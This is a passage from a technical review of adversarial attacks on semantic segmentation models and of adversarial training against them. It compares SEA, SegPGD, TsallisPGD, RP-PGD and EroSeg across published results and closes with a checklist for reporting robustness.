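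The optimiser matters more for SEA's reported lead over the two older attacks. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses in APGD with a shrinking radius, but ran SegPGD and CosPGD without either. At 12/255, this model's accuracy is 17.2 points lower under SEA than under SegPGD, and 28.5 points lower than under CosPGD. When SegPGD and CosPGD also use APGD, the margins are 7.8 and 6.5 points, and SEA uses three times as many iterations. SEA is still the stronger test, but the new losses account for less of its advantage than the original comparison suggests.

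### Comparing the strongest results across papers

No published work compares SEA and TsallisPGD directly, but both attacks were tested on the same UPerNet for Pascal VOC. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU after each attack. The third row combines runs with several constant values of q.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA, three losses | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
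| TsallisPGD, one run | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
| Fixed-q runs combined | 88.6 / 64.4 | 71.2 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 7.3 |
| Class-balanced masked loss, one run | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |

Differences in code or image preparation could distort such a comparison, but both groups ran APGD with masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon losses. At 8/255, their results for each loss agree to within 0.2 points in both accuracy and mIoU, so gaps of a point or more in the 8/255 column are likely to be real.

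At 8/255 and 12/255, the combined Tsallis runs give the lowest accuracy and SEA the lowest mIoU. The same is true for the Segmenter on ADE20K at all three radii. The difference is probably due to the class-balanced loss, which Matyasko and colleagues left out of their comparison. At 8/255, one run with this loss reaches a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD, although it leaves 4.6 percentage points more of the pixels correct. An ensemble of Tsallis and class-balanced runs might beat both, but neither group has tried it.

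Every attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better perturbation may exist. Once several groups have attacked the same model, the best estimate is the lowest score any of them reached. At 8/255, the lowest scores are an accuracy of 71.2% from the combined Tsallis runs and an mIoU of 34.6% from SEA.

### Ten attacks on 22 models

Halmosi and colleagues took the idea of an ensemble further. They ran ten attacks at 8/255 on 22 robust models and six normally trained ones:

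- four APGD attacks from an earlier version of SEA, which used a loss like SegPGD's and a masked loss on normalised logits alongside masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon
- two attacks of their own, which replace APGD's step rule with Adam, an optimiser common in training, and run for 200 iterations
- four attacks that look for small perturbations, including ALMA prox and two versions of DAG

DDC-AT failed here too. Its four models (PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on each of two datasets) still classified at most 0.04% of pixels correctly. Four models that Xu and colleagues had trained on plain PGD attacks reached at most 0.51%, and four trained on SegPGD attacks reached at most 0.19%.

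The results for the last group need some caution, because Gu and colleagues had not released their SegPGD-trained models and Halmosi and colleagues had to train copies. The copy of the Pascal VOC PSPNet has a clean mIoU of only 51.6%, while Gu and colleagues report about 75%. Some of that gap comes from how each group measures mIoU, since the same DDC-AT weights score about 8 points lower in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. After this correction, the Pascal VOC copy is still about 15 points worse than the original. The Cityscapes copy is only about 3 points worse, and it kept 0.01% of its pixels correct under attack. The original Cityscapes model would probably have failed as well, since its mIoU was only 13.0% after 100 iterations of PGD.

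Halmosi and colleagues also conclude that the models of Croce and colleagues are vulnerable, mainly because their evaluation scores mIoU separately for each image. One of these UPerNets scored 13.2% on that measure, although the ten attacks left 71.8% of its pixels correct. The larger set of attacks matters less to the conclusion, since SEA had already brought the two released versions down to 71.7% and 71.0% of pixels correct. The extra attacks are more useful as a safeguard, because Halmosi and colleagues found that different models were vulnerable to different attacks and that none of the ten was always the strongest.

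CosPGD is not among the ten attacks. Halmosi and colleagues cite the finding that SEA dominates CosPGD, which is based on the version of CosPGD with the sigmoid and the fixed step.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The attacks so far fix the radius and count the errors. A minimum-perturbation attack fixes the errors and looks for the smallest radius that produces them. In the formulation of Rony and colleagues, the problem is

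minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to: the predicted class at every pixel of x + δ is wrong,

where the perturbed image must also have valid colour values. In practice, they accept a perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong.

ALMA prox turns each pixel's condition into a penalty with its own multiplier, which grows while the pixel is classified correctly and shrinks once it is misclassified. Each iteration takes a gradient step to lower the weighted sum of the penalties, then shrinks the perturbation by cutting every change larger than a threshold β back to β. The attack finds the best β by repeatedly narrowing an interval, in at most 29 rounds. It measures how close a pixel is to flipping by dividing the true class's lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a model can't appear more robust just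 because its logits are larger.

Such an attack gives a radius for each image, so the evaluator can plot the share of images that survive at every radius without choosing one beforehand. This would have exposed DDC-AT's weakness early. Rony and colleagues tested a DDC-AT version of DeepLabV3 among other models in 2022, and report that they needed an average perturbation below 1/255 for all the models on Cityscapes.

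On robust models, however, ALMA prox was much weaker than APGD with masked cross-entropy in the earlier comparison at 32/255. The 99% threshold also hides partial damage, since an attack that makes 95% of an image's pixels wrong counts as a failure. Halmosi and colleagues try to avoid this by scaling perturbations that are too large down to 8/255 and counting the errors that remain. But if the attack found a perturbation of size 12/255, shrinking it by a third produces one that was not optimized for 8/255.

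Memory can also be a problem. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB to compute the gradients for one full Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels on a large network. Most of the fixed-radius results come from smaller crops, which need less memory.

### Gradient masking and the missing black-box test

All the attacks in SEA use the model's gradients. If those gradients are misleading, attacks with all three losses can fail together, so similar results from them don't show that the model is robust. AutoAttack, which targets classifiers, includes a black-box attack partly for this reason. Croce and colleagues left one out of SEA because designing an efficient black-box attack on segmentation models is a research problem in itself. They warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients, but they consider this unlikely for adversarially trained models.

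A transfer attack, in which the evaluator computes perturbations on one model and applies them to another, is a partial check that takes little compute. If these perturbations reduce the target model's accuracy more than a white-box attack on it does, the white-box attack is too weak. Croce and colleagues tried this on their robust Segmenter for ADE20K, which has a clean accuracy of 69.1%. The table gives its accuracy under attack (in percent).

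| Source of the perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained Segmenter | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Another adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3 | 63.1 | 57.4 |
| SEA on the target itself | 55.3 | 33.3 | 8.9 |

The transfer test shows no sign of gradient masking, but it is not very sensitive. Perturbations from the normally trained model barely affect the target, so they would outperform the white-box attack only if that attack had failed almost completely. The perturbations should come from a robust model, preferably one with an architecture similar to the target's.

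One case in the results of Gu and colleagues fails this check. On Pascal VOC, 100 iterations of white-box PGD lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 trained on SegPGD attacks to 18.2%. Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained PSPNet lowered it further, to 16.9% with 100 iterations of PGD and 13.4% with SegPGD. An attacker without the model's weights therefore did better than the white-box PGD test, so 18.2% overstates the model's robustness. Gu and colleagues present the transfer results as evidence that their training method works, since its models scored higher than the others. That ranking may be right, but the white-box test was too weak. It's unclear from these figures whether the cause was gradient masking or just a fixed step and an unsuitable loss.

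A query-based attack would be a stronger test than transfer, because it adapts to the target. *SegPAR* presents one that uses only the predicted labels and at most about 1,000 queries per image. On a DeepLabV3 for Pascal VOC, it lowered the mIoU from 86.1% to 23.8% by changing 2.2% of the pixels. It can't fill the gap in SEA, though, because it works under a different threat model. It limits how many pixels change and sets each colour value of those pixels to 0 or 255. A limit of 8/255 forbids almost all such changes but allows small ones at every pixel, so a model could withstand either attack and fail under the other.

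*SegPAR* cites recent label-only attacks on segmentation that change all pixels within a bound, which are closer to what SEA lacks. Neither Halmosi and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues include such an attack. Until this kind of test is standard, a claim of robustness deserves more suspicion for a defence that changes the model's gradients, for example by adding noise or a denoising stage, than for plain adversarial training.

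### What a large benchmark can afford

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) instead runs short attacks on many models. Its segmentation part, SemSegBench, covers 76 trained models on four datasets. It attacks each model with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, using 20 iterations per attack, and reports the lowest of the three mIoU scores. The total is 60 iterations per image, a fifteenth of SEA's.

The paper justifies its iteration budget by saying that earlier work found 20 iterations sufficient, especially for comparing models. The evidence from defended models contradicts this. DDC-AT still had an mIoU of 19.0% after 20 iterations of PGD. The same number of iterations also ranked Gu and colleagues' Cityscapes models in the wrong order.

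Undefended models are hard to compare when the radius is too large. At 8/255, nearly all of the models in SemSegBench failed completely, and SemSegBench concludes that attacks of this size are too strong to reveal any correlation with other properties. To tell the models apart, it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead. A smaller radius would be another solution. At 0.25/255, TsallisPGD leaves 32.4% of pixels correct on the normally trained PSPNet for Pascal VOC and 7.2% on the one for Cityscapes, a difference that disappears at 1/255. At such small radii, however, 20 iterations may again be too few.

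SemSegBench is therefore good evidence that ordinary segmentation models have no robustness at 8/255, but its scores are not reliable enough to rank defended models or to show that one of them is safe.

### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a robustness figure for a segmentation model if the report includes the following:

- **Threat model:** the norm and radius, the size of the image crops, and whether background pixels count in the loss and in the score.
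- **Attack:** the loss, the optimiser, the step-size rule, the iterations per run, the number of runs, any larger starting radius, and the rule for choosing the final image.
- **Scores:** clean and attacked pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU, with a class-balanced attack for the mIoU.
- **Iterations:** results from separate runs at two or more budgets, the last of which changes the score by no more than a new random seed does.
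- **Radius:** results at increasing radii until accuracy is close to zero.
- **Losses:** the result of each loss alone as well as the combined worst case, with every loss in the same optimiser.
- **Black-box check:** at least one transfer attack from another robust model, and a query-based attack if the defence could mask gradients.
- **Weights:** a public copy of the model, so that others can repeat the test with stronger attacks.

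## Using the attack inside adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the attack while the network is learning, so that the network learns from perturbed images. It combines two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the training images x with their labels y. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. The weights change at every update, so the attack has to start again each time. An evaluator can run 300 iterations on an image, but training visits every image dozens of times and can run only a few steps per visit. A loss that makes the attack effective within a few steps should therefore help more in training than in testing.

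### What each attack step costs

Each attack step takes one pair of passes through the network, and the weight update takes another. As Croce and colleagues note, k attack steps multiply the computation needed for training by about k + 1. Their Pascal VOC training set has 8,498 images, so 50 epochs (passes through the set) of ordinary training take 424,900 pairs of passes. Five attack steps raise this to about 2.5 million pairs, and 300 steps would raise it to 128 million. At the illustrative speed of 20 pairs per second used earlier, ordinary training would take 6 hours, training with five attack steps 35 hours, and training with 300 steps 74 days. The training runs below use 2 to 7 steps.

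Attacking only half of each batch reduces the factor to k/2 + 1, which is 2.5 for three steps and 4.5 for seven.

With so few steps, the attack may not reach the edge of the allowed range, even with a better loss, which improves the direction of the steps but not their length. Gu and colleagues train with a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255) and a step size of 0.01. If a colour value starts at the lower end of its range, three upward steps only bring it back to its clean level, while seven can take it to the upper end.

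### SegPGD training

Gu and colleagues split each training batch in half, leave one half clean, and run SegPGD on the other. They train the network on the sum of the cross-entropy losses from the two halves. SegPGD's weighting of correctly and wrongly classified pixels is used only to create the perturbations, not in the training loss.

SegPGD differs more from PGD in a short run than in a long one. With three steps, λ takes the values 0, 1/6 and 1/3, so a misclassified pixel never has more than half the weight of a correctly classified one. With seven steps, it has three quarters of that weight by the last step.

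The table gives the mIoU (in percent) of PSPNet under 100 iterations of plain PGD at 8/255, after training with each attack.

| Training attack | VOC, 3 steps | VOC, 7 steps | Cityscapes, 3 steps | Cityscapes, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.9 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD | 14.5 | 19.2 | 13.0 | 23.1 |

On Cityscapes, replacing PGD's loss with SegPGD's during training helps a lot when the attack has three steps but hardly at all when it has seven. Training with three-step PGD produces a model that nearly fails, and switching to SegPGD adds 9.1 points. Increasing PGD to seven steps instead adds 18.9 points but takes 1.8 times the compute, and switching to SegPGD then adds only 0.3 points. When there is enough compute for more steps, adding them helps more than changing the loss.

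The gain on Pascal VOC doesn't follow this pattern. It is larger with seven steps (2.3 points) than with three (0.6 points). Each figure is an average over only two training runs, with no measure of spread, so the gains of 0.3 and 0.6 points could be due to chance. The 2.3-point gain falls to 0.8 points when the test uses 100 iterations of SegPGD instead of PGD, with the two seven-step models scoring 17.0% and 16.2%. A better loss can partly make up for using fewer attack steps, but these results don't reliably show when it will.

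The three-step models trained on half-clean data fail completely under the ten attacks used by Halmosi and colleagues, regardless of which attack was used in training. Those tests don't appear to have included a seven-step SegPGD model, so the models with the best published SegPGD results have never been tested against an ensemble like SEA.

Halmosi and colleagues also trained the same architectures on attacked images only. The table gives results in percent, with PGD training before the slash and SegPGD training after it.

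| Model | Clean mIoU | mIoU under ten attacks | Accuracy under ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 24.3 / 23.3 | 5.4 / 5.9 | 39.3 / 46.2 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 24.7 / 24.2 | 5.7 / 6.2 | 46.2 / 48.0 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 32.7 / 31.2 | 16.4 / 20.3 | 51.5 / 69.8 |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 34.8 / 33.3 | 15.7 / 20.7 | 48.4 / 68.8 |

This is the best evidence that a segmentation loss can help in training. SegPGD training does better on all four models, under attacks that include SEA's losses, and the gains on Cityscapes are large. However, training only on attacked images reduced the models' clean mIoU by half or more, compared with the 66% to 69% that normally trained versions reach.

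The extra attacks also reduced the measured advantage of SegPGD training over PGD training. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the strongest single attack with a loss from SEA left an image-wise mIoU of 17.2% after PGD training and 25.1% after SegPGD training, a gap of about 8 points. With all ten attacks, the gap was 6 points. The SegPGD-trained model was most vulnerable to plain cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser, an attack that SEA doesn't contain.

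### Starting from a robust classifier

Croce and colleagues also tried their own attack losses in adversarial training and report no improvement over cross-entropy. Changing the network's starting weights helped much more. Segmentation backbones usually start as classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ordinary ConvNeXt-T classifier labels 80.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at 4/255. An adversarially trained version labels 72.7% correctly, and 49.5% under the same attack. Croce and colleagues' method, PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), starts the backbone from such a robust classifier and the decoder from random weights, then trains only on attacked images, using plain PGD with cross-entropy at a radius of 4/255.

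The table gives the pixel accuracy (in percent) of a UPerNet on Pascal VOC, clean and under SEA. The cost column gives the equivalent number of ordinary epochs, which is the number of epochs times k + 1.

| Start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
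| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, whether the model becomes robust at all depends on its starting weights. The same budget is enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier, so robust training is harder for segmentation. On ADE20K, after 128 epochs of two-step training, a model initialized with ordinary weights classified 0.4% of pixels correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 45.9% for a model initialized with robust weights.

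With five steps, the robust start adds only 1.9 points at 4/255 and 6.4 at 8/255. It also saves time, since the ordinary start needs six times as many epochs to catch up at these radii. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from a robust start left 56.2% of pixels correct at 4/255, against 52.2% for 128 epochs from an ordinary one. These savings don't account for training the robust classifier, so they are misleading unless someone has already published one for the chosen backbone.

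The two-step and five-step rows from an ordinary start also suggest that compute is better used on more attack steps than on more epochs. Training with five steps for 50 epochs takes a third as much compute as training with two steps for 300 epochs, and leaves 65.3% of pixels correct at 8/255 instead of 44.1%.

The choice of network matters at least as much. When both are trained with the same method, using five attack steps and 50 epochs, a PSPNet on Pascal VOC has an mIoU of 11.2% under SEA at 8/255, while the UPerNet has 34.6%. Croce and colleagues point out that their UPerNet beats the seven-step SegPGD model, a PSPNet, by at least 17.6 points of mIoU. Much of that lead probably comes from the architecture, since their own PSPNet scores below the 17.0% reported for the SegPGD model. However, the 17.0% was measured with 100 iterations of SegPGD, which is an easier test than SEA.

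### Why the two results differ

| | SegPGD training | PIR-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacked images | half | all |
| Training radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack steps | 3 or 7 | 2 or 5 |
| Starting backbone | ordinary classifier | robust classifier |
| Main test | PGD, 100 iterations | SEA |

The two groups may not have changed the same loss. Gu and colleagues changed only the loss that creates the perturbations. Croce and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the loss for creating perturbations, for updating the weights, or for both, and they give no figures. They say the lack of improvement is expected because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon loss good for attacks are harmful in training. That is true of the weight update, but it is no reason to expect perturbations made with this loss to train a network badly.

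The training radius is another possible explanation. At 4/255, the best fixed reweighting lowered the finished UPerNet's accuracy by only 0.2 points more than cross-entropy did, compared with 4.3 points more at 8/255. A loss that strengthens the attack so little can hardly improve training. This explanation is weaker for the early epochs of training from an ordinary initialization, when attacks at 4/255 still make the network misclassify most pixels.

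A robust starting backbone would shorten or remove that early phase. If so, a better loss and a robust backbone partly solve the same problem, and the better loss adds little when training already starts from a robust backbone. The Cityscapes results fit this, since SegPGD helped most where plain PGD training had nearly failed.

The share of attacked images doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Halmosi and colleagues attacked every image, as Croce and colleagues did, and still found a benefit from SegPGD, but with a radius of 8/255, three steps and an ordinary start. Attacking every image doesn't guarantee robustness either, as the 2.6% in the first row of the UPerNet table shows.

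A direct test would train the same UPerNet from each initialization with every image attacked, varying only the loss used in the attack, and evaluate the resulting models with SEA. None of these groups has reported that experiment. Until someone does, a robust backbone with cross-entropy is the better-supported choice.

### RP-PGD: regions and prototypes

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, designed an attack for training that remembers what has happened to each pixel. It sorts pixels into three regions:

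- **True region:** pixels that have been correct on the clean image and at every step so far.
- **Boundary region:** pixels that were correct on the clean image but have been wrong at least once since.
- **False region:** pixels that were already wrong on the clean image.

At step i of N, the region loss is the weighted sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses, divided by the number of pixels, with these weights:

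w_true = (2N − i)/(2N), w_boundary = (i − 1)/(2N), w_false = 1/(2N)

In a three-step attack, the true region's weight falls from 0.83 to 0.67 and then 0.50, the boundary region's weight rises from 0 to 0.17 and then 0.33, and the false region's weight stays at 0.17. The main change from SegPGD is that the model's original mistakes no longer gain weight along with the newly flipped pixels. Zhang and colleagues support this change with a test on a PSPNet, where fewer than 1% of the original mistakes became correct during 100 iterations of PGD. This result also supports an assumption behind SegPGD's first step, which ignores these pixels.

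A drawback of the permanent boundary region is that it gives little weight to pixels that the attack needs to flip again. A pixel that flips and then regains its correct label stays in the region, with the lower weight. At step 3 of 7, such a pixel has a weight of 0.14, while a pixel that never flipped has 0.79. SegPGD would return the first pixel to the group of correctly classified pixels, with a weight of 0.86.

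The second part of the loss acts on the network's internal features. For each class c predicted in the true region, the attack averages the feature vectors of the pixels with that label. This average is the prototype P_c. The prototype loss measures how similar the prototypes of different classes are:

L_P = (1/M) · Σ cos(P_c, P_d), over classes c ≠ d

where M is the number of pairs of classes and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Raising L_P makes the classes harder to tell apart. The full loss is 0.75 · L_R + 0.25 · L_P, where L_R is the region loss, and the attack takes ordinary PGD steps with it.

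An ablation ran the attack for 100 iterations on a PSPNet trained with three-step PGD on Pascal VOC. Using the true region alone reduced mIoU to 13.4%, using all three regions reduced it to 9.8%, and adding the prototype loss reduced it to 7.7%. The prototype loss alone reduced it only to 26.2%. Gu and colleagues had reported 9.7% for 100 iterations of SegPGD on a model of the same kind. If the two models are comparable, the region weights do no better than SegPGD, and the advantage comes from adding the prototype loss.

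Zhang and colleagues use DDC-AT's training settings, in which half of each batch is clean. The table gives mIoU (in percent) under 100 iterations of PGD for models trained with SegPGD (before the slash) and RP-PGD (after it).

| Model | 3 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 14.5 / 18.7 | 19.2 / 23.1 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 13.0 / 18.6 | 23.1 / 26.0 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC | 18.2 / 22.8 | 23.1 / 28.1 |
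| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 15.2 / 22.7 | 25.3 / 29.9 |

The gains are 2.9 to 7.5 points, appear on every model, and are larger than SegPGD's gains over PGD in most of the same settings. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged seven runs per experiment, but their PSPNet figures for PGD and SegPGD training match those of Gu and colleagues to the second decimal, so the baselines seem to come from the earlier paper. Differences between the two groups' training code could therefore account for part of the gain.

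The tests are much weaker than SEA. They consist of PGD with up to 100 iterations, three older attacks from work on classifiers, SegPGD and RP-PGD. The transfer results show that the PGD test is too weak. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet and applied them to the DeepLabV3 trained with three-step RP-PGD. On Pascal VOC, these lowered its mIoU to 17.8% with SegPGD and 15.1% with RP-PGD, compared with 22.8% under white-box PGD. On Cityscapes, its mIoU was 16.7% under transferred RP-PGD perturbations and 22.7% under white-box PGD. DDC-AT and the half-clean SegPGD models fell to nearly zero under stronger attacks, and the RP-PGD models could well do the same.

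### EroSeg: from uncertain pixels to confident ones

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* introduced EroSeg in January 2026. The attack starts with pixels that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, then gradually adds more confident ones. The idea is that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so flipping the least confident pixels first should weaken the predictions for their more stable neighbours.

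A pixel's confidence is its largest class probability, which for a correct pixel is p_y. At step t, the attack counts only correct pixels whose confidence is below the threshold

τ_t = 1 − (1 − τ_0) · exp(−βt), with τ_0 = 0.8 and β = 0.8

It multiplies each counted pixel's cross-entropy by 0.7 if the pixel belongs to an object and by 0.3 if it is background, then averages the results over all pixels.

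The threshold rises quickly, from 0.91 at the first step to 0.96 at the second, 0.98 at the third and above 0.999 at the seventh. A correct pixel above 0.98 has little influence under cross-entropy anyway, although many such pixels can add up. EroSeg therefore soon becomes masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects, and it has no protection against pixels flipping back. The object weights may explain much of its strength, because the experiments report only mIoU, in which background counts as one class. The rule is also odd for Cityscapes, which has no background class. It gives the lower weight to class 0, which is road in the dataset's usual training numbering.

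To show that confident pixels are poor targets, the paper attacks only pixels with a confidence of 1 and finds almost no effect. But the cross-entropy gradient is zero at p_y = 1, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the image. The result is due to the loss and doesn't establish that the pixels are stable.

The training experiments use PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, at a radius of 8/255. Each model is tested against PGD with 10 iterations, PGD with 20, and CW, another older attack on classifiers. For each training attack, the table gives the average of the twelve resulting mIoU scores, in percent.

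| Training attack | 3 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| SegPGD | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| CosPGD | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| RP-PGD | 29.8 | 32.7 |
| EroSeg | 30.9 | 34.0 |

EroSeg training has the highest score on all twelve tests at both step counts. Its average lead over RP-PGD is slightly more than one percentage point. The lead looks about twice as large in the paper, which compares EroSeg's averages with 28.65% and 31.53% for "existing methods", a category that pools the four other attacks.

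The same table is also an independent check on the older attacks. SegPGD training does worse on average than plain PGD training, the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found. RP-PGD training still beats PGD training, but by only about 1.3 points with three steps and 1.2 with seven. On the three-step DeepLabV3 for Pascal VOC, RP-PGD and PGD training score 21.06% and 21.05% under 20 iterations of PGD, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a lead of 4.7 points in that setting, so gains of this size seem to depend on who does the training.

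EroSeg's gain was tested against the weakest attacks. Going from 10 to 20 iterations of PGD lowers the mIoU of its seven-step PSPNet on Pascal VOC from 32.7% to 21.9%, so the score was still falling fast when the test stopped. A one-point lead at 20 iterations is weak evidence of a lead after 300 iterations with a better loss. The EroSeg model also has the highest clean mIoU in every setting, which may be a warning sign, because Halmosi and colleagues found that models with nearly normal clean performance tended to fail under strong attacks. The high clean score could mean that EroSeg perturbs the training images less effectively. The paper lists a parameter α = 0.001 without defining it. If this is the step size, three steps move a colour value by at most a tenth of the radius.

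TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues designed for evaluation, uses nearly the reverse order: it starts with confident pixels and ends with plain cross-entropy. The table shows each pixel's share of influence in the three-pixel example, assuming all three belong to objects.

| Attack and stage | Pixel A (p_y = 0.95) | Pixel B (p_y = 0.55) | Pixel C (p_y = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EroSeg, step 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
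| EroSeg, step 2 onwards | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| TsallisPGD, start | 36% | 64% | <0.1% |
| TsallisPGD, end | 3% | 30% | 66% |

Each order could suit its purpose. An attack with three steps has little chance of flipping pixel A, so it does better to use them all on B. An attack with 300 iterations that begin at twice the allowed radius could flip A, and starting on A early leaves time to finish. This explanation is untested, because neither paper tried the other's order. All six schedules that Matyasko and colleagues compared begin with the most confident pixels, and the EroSeg experiments vary the starting threshold only between 0.5 and 0.95, always adding more confident pixels as the attack proceeds.
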